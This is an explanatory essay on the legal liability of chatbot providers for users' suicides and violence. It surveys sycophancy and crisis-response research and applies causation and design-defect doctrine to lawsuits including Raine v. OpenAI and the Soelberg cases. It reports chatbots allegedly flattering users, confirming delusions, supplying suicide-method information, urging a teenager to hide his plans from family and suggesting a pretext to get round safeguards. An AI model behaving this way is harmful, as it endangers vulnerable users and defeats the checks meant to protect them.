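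Users may also seek out sycophancy. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbot styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people were somewhat less willing to return to an extra-sycophantic chatbot than to the ordinary one, so there may be a limit to how much flattery people want.

Another three-week randomized study, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), compared daily conversations with a companion chatbot to daily word games and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, cite a four-week trial of 981 people in which those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and socialized less. But participants largely chose how much to use it, so the link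 may exist because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

The same problem affects longer studies. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service offering conversations with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Initial chatbot use did not directly predict later well-being. It had a very small indirect link to it: heavy users tended to remain heavy users, spend less time with others in person and report lower well-being. The researchers measured later use, time with others and later well-being in the same follow-up survey, so unhappiness could have led to more chatbot use and less company rather than the reverse.

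### How current chatbots answer people in crisis

The harm chatbots do depends on how a bad reply affects someone in danger and how often people in danger get one. Tests of the models can help estimate how often people in danger get bad replies.

Current models do well when the danger is plain. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots recognized most psychiatric emergencies from a single message containing all the clinical details. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each began with a user disclosing suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot's first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of them.

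The chatbots differed in how long they kept recommending outside help after the user declined it, which the script allowed up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues tested two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner. But persistence is an imperfect measure of care. The Claude models kept asking whether the user was safe, while Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely did once the user had changed the subject. When the chatbots urged outside help, they asked what was keeping the user from seeking it in only 2% of replies. Nepal and colleagues say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be.

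Models can also recognize a crisis but give an incomplete answer. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 models against criteria written by clinicians. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it left out a necessary step, such as naming the right crisis service.

Danger that emerges gradually is harder for chatbots to handle. Peart and colleagues wrote an everyday conversation of 21 messages in which a user mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. They either put all the signs in the last message or spread them throughout the conversation, then compared the chatbots' replies with standards set by three mental health support workers.

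| Share of conversations meeting the standard | Signs in one message | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations. It tested them on conversations in which people asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide. Such requests are much easier to recognize as signs of risk than a few remarks about sleep and missed classes. In May 2026, OpenAI called recognizing risk that becomes clear only over time "a difficult, long-term challenge". Missing such signs is a failure to help, which is different from encouraging someone to do something dangerous.

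*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing encouragement. It replayed real conversations from 18 users with delusions and had newer models write the next reply. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% in the original conversations, most of which were with older models. But including 350 more earlier messages raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

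The results also depend on how the user reaches the model. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 30,000 replies from five chatbots. When asked the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous, the chatbots answered directly 4.6% of the time in the companies' own apps and 24.8% of the time through the interface that other companies use to build products on the same models. People using those products may therefore lack safeguards that the model's developer has added to its own app.

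### People in distress and the 0.15% estimate

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people. The company warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that the estimate may change. It has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of them.

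The estimate doesn't show that the chatbot harmed these people, because it doesn't measure how they felt before they opened ChatGPT or whether they felt better or worse afterwards. Many people are suicidal for reasons unrelated to chatbots. In the United States alone, 12.8 million adults seriously considered suicide in 2023, according to figures in Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*. A product with hundreds of millions of users would reach many such people even if it had no effect on them.

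Some people also go to a chatbot because they are in distress. Ajmani and colleagues collected 53 first-person accounts of using one during a mental health crisis. People described having no access to a professional or being afraid of burdening others. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Most were already receiving care, and their most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden others. A high rate of suicidal conversations could therefore mean that a chatbot harms people, that people in trouble find it easy to talk to, or both.

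Peart and colleagues cite a representative poll of 2,000 British adults for the charity Mental Health UK, in which 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health. Of these, 66% found it beneficial and 20% said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis, while 11% reported receiving harmful information about suicide and 9% said it had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. We cannot calculate a net effect from these figures, because some users would have avoided the crisis or had the same thoughts without a chatbot, and the poll could not include anyone who had died.

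The evidence of benefit is stronger for chatbots designed as therapy. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with such a chatbot than on a waiting list. But Varadarajan and colleagues note that clinical trials tend to exclude people with acute or high-risk conditions, the group at issue in most of the lawsuits. In their own survey, people with and without recent suicidal thoughts reported benefits, but those with such thoughts described more harmful behavior by the chatbot and more reliance on it.

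A provider can fairly cite these benefits against the claim that its chatbot does more harm than good. They are a weaker answer to a family who says the chatbot caused a relative's death, because it could have caused that death even if it prevents more deaths than it causes overall.

### From intentions to injuries

The experiments on sycophancy show that a chatbot's replies can change how people judge their own conduct, what they say they intend to do and, in low-stakes tasks, what they choose. None of them measured injuries or deaths, and intentions are an uncertain guide to those because people often don't do what they intend. Nepal and colleagues point out that programs encouraging people to seek help have improved attitudes toward seeking it but, on average, have not made people more likely to do so. Encouragement to do something dangerous might likewise change attitudes without changing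 behavior. But a little encouragement may be enough to make someone in a crisis act, and an average over healthy volunteers would not reveal that.

A direct experiment would also have to be very large because suicide is rare. About 15 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of that rate within a year, researchers would need more than 150,000 people in each of two groups. If they studied people at much higher risk, of whom 1 in 100 would otherwise die within the year, about 2,300 in each group would be enough. But it would be least acceptable to assign an encouraging chatbot to these people.

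A provider could ethically run a randomized trial of a new safeguard that it cannot give everyone at once. It could introduce the safeguard for a random half of users first and compare emergencies and deaths in the two groups. Researchers could also study sudden changes to a model as natural experiments. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. Researchers could check whether emergencies among users rose and fell with the update, though other events in the same weeks might also have affected the numbers. Either study would require linking chat records to medical or death records, with strong protection for users' privacy. Providers hold the chat records, and Moore and colleagues have urged them to share anonymized data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and public health authorities.

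## Does the user's own decision clear the provider?

Even if a family could prove that the user would not have come to harm without the chatbot's encouragement, the provider could still answer that the user made the decision. In the trekker's case, it could argue that she climbed the mountain herself and knew better than anyone how ill she felt. Lawyers call a later act that takes over responsibility in this way a *novus actus interveniens* (Latin for "a new act intervening"), or a superseding cause. If the user's decision counts as one, the provider is not liable for the harm that followed.

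### Free, deliberate and informed acts

The best-known version of this doctrine comes from Hart and Honoré. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on English criminal cases, quotes their rule. A second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" act normally relieves the first person of responsibility, provided that the second person intends to exploit the situation and the two are not working together. The rule rests on the idea that an act governed by one person's will cannot also be somebody else's doing. Suppose a painter carelessly leaves a ladder against a house and a burglar climbs it. The ladder is a but-for cause of the theft, but we attribute the theft to the burglar.

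In *Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the rule to a man who had supplied heroin to another man, who injected himself and died. The judges held that the supplier had not caused the death, because informed adults of sound mind make their own decisions. *Novus Actus and Beyond* finds it strange to treat an addict craving a dose as a model of free choice.

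Someone who acts on encouragement acts for a reason another person gave them, whereas the burglar only took an opportunity. Hart and Honoré treat such encouragement as a separate category, *inducing*. On their account, the person induced understands what the other has said, acts at least partly because of it, and forms the intention to act only after hearing it. The inducer normally also wants the act to happen.

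A chatbot's encouragement does not fit this account well. If the trekker had already resolved to reach the pass, the chatbot did not induce her to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which someone reminds a man already driven by hatred how much he hates his intended victim. Hart and Honoré hesitate to call such a reminder a cause of the killing. But resolve can weaken, and a trekker who asks whether she should carry on has reopened the question. She may set off the next morning with a new intention.

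The provider also doesn't want her to die, so it is not an inducer in the full sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a looser principle, that we bear more of the risk when we give others a reason to do something than when we merely give them an opportunity. A chatbot gives her an opportunity if it tells her where the path starts, but it gives her a reason if it tells her that most trekkers feel like this and the view will be worth it.

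Whether the user's own decision breaks the chain of causation matters more in a civil suit than in a criminal trial. A person who encourages a crime can be guilty as an accomplice even if someone else's free choice was the direct cause. Tort law, under which people sue for injuries, has no separate category for accomplices, so a family may recover nothing if the user's decision breaks the chain.

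### Age, illness, delusion and false information

According to the English criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, a person's choice can break the chain of causation only if they are old enough to be responsible, are of sound mind, fully know what they are doing, and are not under pressure or stress resulting from the first party's conduct. Many of the users in the lawsuits would not meet all of these conditions.

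Youth weakens the rule but doesn't remove it, since a 16-year-old can be held responsible for many choices, including most crimes. Youth also makes some bad choices easier to predict. In *Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders on a seaside outing damaged some yachts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that because such behavior is predictable, it may well not clear the government department that took them there.

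Mental illness is a matter of degree too. A depressed person may still be able to choose a doctor or make a will. If they plan a suicide over several weeks, the choice looks deliberate, but whether it is also free depends on how far the illness has narrowed the options they can see. A deluded person may also act deliberately, for what would be a good reason if the delusion were true. For example, a man may knowingly attack his mother because he falsely believes she is about to kill him.

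The trekker is an adult, and nothing suggests that she was mentally ill, but she relied on false information. The chatbot told her that her symptoms were ordinary, so the risk she accepted was of an unpleasant day, not of death. Suppose instead that she is an expedition doctor who recognizes her altitude sickness and asks the chatbot for a pep talk. Even if the chatbot says the same thing, it doesn't mislead her, so her decision does much more to clear the provider.

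Under Williams's condition, the pressure has to result from the defendant's conduct, which matters for users who have come to depend on a chatbot. Any loneliness they felt before the first conversation would not count, but the chatbot's deepening of it might.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg held that an act can belong both to the person who does it and to someone who influenced them. He compared influencing someone to pulling a trigger. If a slight pull is enough, the character of the person who acts explains most of what happened. If the pull has to be hard because that person would otherwise have resisted, the act belongs partly to whoever pulled. Feinberg also held that the more a reaction could be expected, the less it clears the person who prompted it, even if the reaction is voluntary.

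*Novus Actus and Beyond* uses Feinberg's ideas to explain two English cases. In *Wallace*, a woman severely maimed her former lover, who obtained euthanasia in Belgium after his doctors ruled out any improvement. The Court of Appeal wanted the jury to consider whether his suicide had been reasonably foreseeable. The jury still did not convict her of murder, which shows how much weight people give to a victim's own decision. In *Field*, a man spent months secretly making another man doubt his own sanity, then encouraged him to drink heavily, hoping it would kill him. It did, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, comparing the victim to a weak swimmer who goes out to sea because a false friend has promised to rescue him.

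*Novus Actus and Beyond* finds the comparison strained, since people do not usually drink in company for safety. The comparison may fit some chatbot conversations better, because a user who reads that the chatbot is "not going anywhere" may feel that somebody is keeping watch, even though no person has read the conversation.

Under Feinberg's approach, providers can also argue that the chatbot does little to explain the act if the user was so desperate that almost anything could have set it off. *Novus Actus and Beyond* makes an exception for someone who consciously exploits another person's weakness. A provider doesn't want a user to die, but it may know about the weakness. A company whose filters have flagged hundreds of a user's messages for self-harm has much more reason than a stranger to expect a suicide.

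### Suicide as a superseding cause

American courts long took a strict view of suicide, treating it as the person's own intervening choice. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1882), a passenger injured in a train collision became mentally disordered and killed himself eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that the railroad was not liable because his own act was the legal cause of his death. Under the general rule, someone who carelessly injures another person does not have to pay for that person's later suicide.

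Courts made exceptions, including one for injuries that make the victim insane or produce an uncontrollable impulse to die. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court also allowed claims against people who intentionally cause serious mental distress that leads to suicide, even if the victim understood the act. If the defendant was merely careless, the court still required an uncontrollable impulse. Hospitals and jails can also be liable if they fail to protect someone in their charge who they know is suicidal.

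The exception for uncontrollable impulses does not fit many chatbot cases well. Someone who discusses suicide for weeks and sets a date appears to be in control, and a defense lawyer will say so. But if the person keeps putting off the date, they may be looking for a reason not to go through with it.

A broader objection to the rule is that if conduct is careless because someone might respond to it in a certain way, it would be odd for that response to excuse the careless party. A hospital that leaves a suicidal patient unwatched cannot excuse itself by pointing to the patient's choice, because the risk of that choice was the reason for watching. The House of Lords reasoned this way in *Reeves* (1999), where a prisoner whom the police knew to be a suicide risk killed himself in a cell. The judges held the police liable even though he was of sound mind, but they halved the damages.

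This objection works only if the defendant had a duty to guard against suicide. Any company with millions of customers can foresee that some will kill themselves, but we do not hold a bookshop responsible whenever a reader does. The law firm Tyson & Mendes expected OpenAI to argue that it owed no duty to prevent suicide without a special relationship. The firm thought OpenAI might also cite cases in which courts did not treat dangerous content, such as a book about suicide, as the legal cause of a reader's death. The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI's own product created the danger. If a court agrees and finds that suicide was one of the dangers OpenAI had to guard against, the user's choice can hardly be a superseding cause. If OpenAI owed no duty, the negligence claim fails regardless of how free the user's choice was.

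### People who urged others on

In 1970, the Los Angeles radio station KHJ, which was popular with teenagers, ran a contest in which the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the area could win cash. Two teenagers chased him in separate cars at up to 80 miles an hour, and one of them forced another motorist, Ronald Weirum, off the road, killing him. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station's owner. The judges reasoned that the teenagers' reckless driving did not clear the station because it was a foreseeable result of the contest. They required no special relationship between the station and Weirum, since the station had created the danger itself, and they rejected its free speech defense.

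California courts have not extended this to everything an audience might act on. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), an appeals court refused to hold the singer Ozzy Osbourne and his record company liable for the suicide of a 19-year-old listener. The song had been recorded years earlier and, unlike the station's live announcements, did not urge anyone to do a particular thing at a particular time. A chatbot is closer to the radio station, and it goes further by replying within seconds to one person about what that person is about to do.

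The criminal cases involve individuals rather than companies. Suicide is not a crime in most of the United States, so encouraging it does not make someone an accomplice to a crime. Many states have made encouraging or assisting suicide a separate offense, but Massachusetts had not, so its prosecutors charged Michelle Carter with manslaughter. In 2014, Carter, then 17, had urged Conrad Roy, 18, to kill himself. The judge who convicted her relied less on her many text messages than on what she did after Roy broke off his attempt. She told him by phone to go back to it, then called nobody for help. In the judge's view, Roy had ended the chain of his own choices when he stopped.

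Binder and Chiesa (2019), in *The Puzzle of Inciting Suicide*, call Carter's conviction unprecedented because it treated verbal encouragement of an apparently voluntary suicide as homicide. They also find the 15-month sentence puzzlingly light if Carter killed Roy on purpose. They attribute this to our seeing suicide both as a harm to prevent and as a choice to respect.

William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse in Minnesota, posed online as a suicidal young woman and made false suicide pacts with strangers. Two people he had corresponded with, one in England and one in Canada, killed themselves. Minnesota had made it a crime to advise, encourage or assist a suicide. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the state's supreme court struck down the bans on advising and encouraging suicide as violations of free speech, but kept the ban on assisting it. The court held that words alone can be assistance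 if they give a particular person practical help. A trial judge later convicted him of assisting one of the deaths.

Carter and Melchert-Dinkel deliberately urged on people they knew to be suicidal. No employee of a provider does that, so a family suing one would normally have to argue carelessness rather than intent. *Carter* still implies that encouragement matters most when it reverses a decision to stop. *Melchert-Dinkel* suggests that giving practical help carries more legal risk for a speaker than expressing sympathy or approval. Free-speech arguments could therefore protect a provider more against a claim about a chatbot's tone than against a claim that it supplied instructions, if courts treat its replies as speech at all.

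*Weirum* is the closest of the three, because a business seeking an audience encouraged dangerous behavior without wanting anyone to get hurt. But Weirum was a bystander, so the court did not decide what the station would have owed a contestant who knew the risk and crashed alone.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, their son began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork, and within months it became his closest confidant. By March 2025, he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. They allege that he told ChatGPT about several suicide attempts, and that it gave him technical information about methods, commented on his preparations on the night he died, and offered to help him write a suicide note.

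They also allege that ChatGPT drew him away from people who could have helped. After he had a difficult talk with his mother, it told him it was wise not to open up to her about his pain. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find evidence of his plans and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep the evidence hidden.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's filters flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. ChatGPT's memory included his age, yet OpenAI neither ended the conversations nor alerted his parents. His parents blame two changes to the model's instructions. In May 2024, OpenAI replaced its rule against discussing self-harm with an instruction to keep the conversation going, and in February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed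 content. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether OpenAI and Altman rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market.

In its answer of November 2025, OpenAI cited Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts and the more than 100 times ChatGPT referred him to help. It also blamed what it called his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*, OpenAI says he broke its rules by using ChatGPT as a minor without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm, and getting around its safety measures. In the filing, as quoted by PC Gamer, OpenAI attributes the harm to this conduct "in whole or in part", so it can still ask for reduced damages if his conduct does not clear it completely.

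OpenAI filed the chat transcripts under seal. According to its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the family had chosen by December 2025 to keep only part of them sealed.

Edelson replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", including a boy who had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Carrier Management reports. The family also accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety, according to The Decoder.

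The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the complaint itself includes messages in which ChatGPT suggested getting help and one in which Raine wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

But a person can have suicidal thoughts for a long time without having decided to act on them. By the parents' account, their son first attempted suicide in March 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. If so, he may have formed the intention only after ChatGPT had begun to influence him, which is one of Hart and Honoré's conditions for inducing. The family's best evidence on this point is his wish for someone to stop him. It resembles the moment in *Carter* when Roy broke off his attempt, although Raine only wanted to be stopped and had not given up his plan. Raine's repeated attempts are OpenAI's best evidence that he would have gone on regardless of ChatGPT's influence.

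Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, written before OpenAI answered the lawsuit, notes that Raine often got around the model's safeguards. The essay is generally skeptical of attempts to apply liability law to AI, but concludes that the facts as alleged "do not look good for OpenAI". According to OpenAI, a California court has since combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding.

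### Is it misuse to discuss suicide with a chatbot?

Manufacturers must design for *foreseeable misuse*. For example, people stand on chairs to reach high shelves, so a chair must be designed not to collapse when they do, even if it carries a warning against it. The Raines plead foreseeable misuse as part of California's test for a defective design, which is based on how safely a product performs when people use it in an "intended or reasonably foreseeable manner". Under California's standard jury instructions, a manufacturer that blames misuse must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Applying these rules to ChatGPT assumes that a court accepts it as a product.

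OpenAI's argument is weak under this test because the company could expect teenagers to use ChatGPT without asking a parent. Raine's parents allege that it had no age check to prevent this. In California, minors can generally cancel contracts, as can the heirs of a minor who has died, so the terms of use may not have bound Raine.

OpenAI's ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm is evidence that the company foresaw such use, as are its filters for detecting it and its instructions to the model on how to respond. OpenAI later estimated that more than a million people a week discuss possible suicidal plans with ChatGPT, which is far too many to call the use extraordinary.

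The argument about getting around safety measures is stronger. A user who works hard to defeat a safeguard shows determination, and no provider can block every attempt. But OpenAI knew that people would try, and a user who only has to give a false reason shows less determination. The Raines allege that ChatGPT itself suggested the pretext their son then used. If the transcripts confirm this, it will be hard to call his conduct unforeseeable.

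A provider might instead argue that users accept the risk when they choose to talk to a chatbot. *Risks Not Assumed* opposes this defense and notes that many people are not fully aware of the harms AI can cause. A person can accept only a risk they know about. A warning that ChatGPT "can make mistakes" prepares users for factual errors, such as a wrong date, but not for the possibility that a chatbot will help them plan their suicide.

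The user's conduct still matters. Under a California law, companies that develop, modify or use AI cannot defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (California Legislature, 2025). They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. OpenAI can therefore argue that Raine's actions contributed to his death, even if it cannot show that they were the only legal cause.

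### Two suits over Stein-Erik Soelberg

Two estates are suing OpenAI over the conversations that Stein-Erik Soelberg had with ChatGPT before he killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. First County Bank, representing Adams's estate, sued in California state court in December 2025. Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court later that month.

Lyons alleges that over hundreds of hours ChatGPT told Soelberg that he was not crazy and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him, and finally convinced him that his mother wanted to kill him. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, Lyons also says that Soelberg was "more than ready to believe" in this delusional world. Lyons thus concedes that Soelberg was already vulnerable, but this does not by itself clear OpenAI.

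*OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the federal suit duplicative of the state case and asked the federal court to dismiss it or pause it until the state case was over. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. He pointed out that ChatGPT might have caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions and violence without having caused Soelberg's by encouraging self-harm. OpenAI's duty to warn depends on what it knew or should have known, which could also differ between the two risks. The ruling allows both cases to continue but does not decide whether OpenAI is liable in either.

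Adams took no part in the conversations, so OpenAI cannot point to any decision of hers. The intervening act is her son's, and the closest precedent is *Weirum*, in which the court held a business liable to a stranger for the foreseeable recklessness of the people it had encouraged. OpenAI can reply that a chatbot company has much less reason to expect a killing than the organizer of a race has to expect reckless driving. The allegation that ChatGPT named people close to the son as enemies weakens that reply, because if someone tells a frightened man that his mother is trying to kill him, she is the person he is most likely to attack.

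The son's suicide may be easier to foresee, because providers know that many users are suicidal. But his estate must overcome the older rule about suicide, and his own conduct counts against its claim in a way it doesn't count against his mother's. Some jurors may also be reluctant to compensate the estate of a man who killed someone, even if they believe he was ill.

Soelberg's delusions help both estates argue that his acts were not free and informed. If he sincerely believed that he was defending himself, he was not exploiting a situation ChatGPT had created in the way that the burglar exploited the ladder. But his illness alone does not show that OpenAI should have foreseen either death. Each estate needs evidence of that from the conversations, and messages about threats from his mother may be strong evidence in only one of the two cases.

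### When a vulnerable user makes the provider more responsible

A user's age or illness can lessen the user's responsibility without increasing the provider's. Suppose a man with severe depression hides it from everyone and asks a chatbot one ordinary question about train times before he dies. His illness makes him less to blame, but the provider didn't contribute to it and had no way of noticing it. A user's age or illness counts against the provider only if the provider helped cause it, or knew or had good reason to know of it and failed to take suitable care.

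| Feature of the user | Why it lessens the user's responsibility | When it adds to the provider's |
|---|---|---|
| Youth | Less experience and self-control | The provider knows or should suspect the user's age |
| Mental illness | Fewer options seem open | The user mentions it, or the conversation makes it plain |
| Delusion | A harmful act seems necessary | The chatbot confirms or enlarges the delusion |
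| False information | The user does not see the danger | The chatbot supplies it or vouches for it |
| Dependence | Other people's advice carries less weight | The chatbot fosters it |

False information and dependence are often the clearest grounds for holding a provider responsible, because the chatbot can mislead a user who was well before or make them dependent. When the user is young or mentally ill, the provider's responsibility depends much more on what it knew. A teenager who convincingly claims to be 30 gives the provider less reason to take special care, although the lie does not make the teenager any more mature.

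Being an adult does not by itself make a person's decision free. Zane Shamblin was 23 when he died by suicide, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* reports that his parents blame ChatGPT for his mental illness as well as his death. After he indicated on his last morning that it was time, ChatGPT allegedly sent him an approving farewell. OpenAI's strongest argument would be that he had decided independently and the farewell changed nothing, while his parents' would be that ChatGPT had shaped, over months, the state of mind in which he decided.

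Hart and Honoré's rule applies most strongly to an adult who is lucid, well informed and under no pressure from the chatbot. Anyone who thinks such a person's choice deserves respect will find it hard to say that the provider caused the death. But respecting a choice does not require encouraging it, and a provider whose chatbot did so could still deserve blame for the encouragement, even if no court ordered it to pay damages for the death.

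## Did the provider owe a safer design or a warning?

A family can also argue that the chatbot was dangerous before the conversation began, regardless of what the user decided. Its makers chose how readily it would agree with people, how much it would remember about them and whether it would ever end a conversation. If one of these choices made it unreasonably dangerous, the chatbot has a *design defect*, a flaw in the plan for a product rather than in how one copy was made. A ladder designed with its rungs too far apart is defective even if the factory followed the plans exactly.

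Families usually bring such a claim in two forms. In negligence, they must show that the provider took too little care, so evidence of rushed testing is important. Under *strict liability*, the maker of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes even if the maker was careful, but the family must still prove that the defect caused the harm.

### Two tests for a defective design

Under the *consumer expectations test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in an intended or foreseeable way. Under the *risk-utility test*, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, usually in comparison with a safer design the maker could have used.

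California allows an injured person to use either the consumer-expectations test or the risk-benefit test. Under the risk-benefit test, its supreme court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court reserved the consumer-expectations test for dangers that people can judge from everyday experience, such as a car exploding at a stoplight. How a wheel should behave in a particular collision is a question for engineers. Many other states require the injured person to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

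The trekker's family would probably prefer the first test, because people can see without an engineer's help that an adviser should not urge a sick woman up a mountain. The provider could answer that people have no settled expectations of such a new technology. But even people who know that a chatbot can be mistaken do not expect it to praise them for ignoring symptoms.

Under the second test, the family would propose a model trained to tell people with her symptoms to go down. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out a difficulty with such proposals: no programmer wrote the harmful reply. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know at a precise level why a model chooses some words over others. A family therefore can't point to a faulty line of code, but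 it may not have to. Researchers can show that one drug is safer than another without knowing how either works, and an expert could likewise compare how two versions of a model reply to the same conversations.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has already made such a comparison in public. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were then using. Users soon noticed that the updated model praised almost anything, including, in one widely shared example, a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and restored the previous version within about a day.

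According to OpenAI, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Together with other changes, this weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy, and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the effect worse. The update did well on the usual tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

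An ordinary user would expect an assistant to be polite, but not to applaud dangerous decisions, so the update seems to fail the consumer expectations test. It also seems to fail the risk-utility test, because the extra praise had little benefit beyond pleasing people and OpenAI had a safer alternative in the version it had been running the week before. OpenAI could reply that the update also contained real improvements, but it would then have to explain why it could not have released them without the flattery.

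OpenAI might also object that a quick repair should not count as an admission of fault. Federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use later repairs to prove a defect, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. California's supreme court, however, allowed such evidence in strict liability cases in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). A family might not need it here, since the safer version existed before the update. The testers' doubts would also help a negligence claim, because they suggest that OpenAI had some notice of the problem.

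But the update was in use for only a few days, and it cannot explain most of the deaths in the lawsuits. Adam Raine died on April 11, two weeks before its release. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) obscures this by listing five people who used GPT-4o, including Raine, and saying that OpenAI has since admitted that the model's replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing the withdrawn update, so families need separate evidence about the versions before and after it.

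Allan Brooks, a Canadian who is also suing OpenAI, spent three weeks in May 2025 discussing mathematics with ChatGPT, after OpenAI had restored the older version. He came to believe that he had made a discovery that could break the world's encryption. When he asked whether ChatGPT was only role-playing, it assured him that it was not. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the log and found, according to Florida, that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. One conversation that went badly wrong can't show how the model usually behaved, but Brooks's question matters under the consumer expectations test because a person who asks whether any of this is real expects a straight answer.

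Florida also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, in which the chatbot said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This is weaker evidence, because "yes" may have been the right answer to many of the questions.

### Memory, manner and length

The first group of families to ask for joint handling of their cases in California also objected to human-like mannerisms, round-the-clock availability, replies that keep the conversation going and a memory that stores intimate details. Their petition is filed with the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026).

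Memory is the hardest of these to call a defect in itself. OpenAI introduced it in 2024, switched on by default, and it saves users from repeating themselves. It can also make a chatbot safer, for example by recalling that a user asking about bridges spoke of suicide last week. The better complaint is that a provider used memory to personalize replies but not to recognize danger. OpenAI's later "safety summaries", which carry forward earlier signs of risk, suggest that a safer design was feasible, though OpenAI could argue that it was not yet feasible when a particular user died.

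A human-like manner also has benefits. People find it easier to talk to a chatbot that answers in ordinary sentences, and a lonely user may find some comfort in it. But a chatbot can write naturally without pretending to be a person. The invented characters on Character.AI allegedly stammered, displayed dots as if they were typing, and in many cases insisted that they were real people. A provider could stop its characters from claiming to be real and lose very little. Florida goes further and objects to ChatGPT's use of "I" and "you". It is doubtful that removing those words would have saved anyone, and a court weighing risk against utility would want evidence that it would.

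Safeguards that weaken in long conversations are probably the easiest design flaw to challenge. Drivers wouldn't accept brakes that gradually stopped working after ten miles, particularly if the manufacturer knew. Until OpenAI admitted the weakness in August 2025, users had no reason to suspect that a chatbot would become less likely to recommend a crisis line as a conversation went on. A provider could reduce the danger by checking long conversations with a separate model or by starting a new conversation after a certain length, though restarting would lose some continuity.

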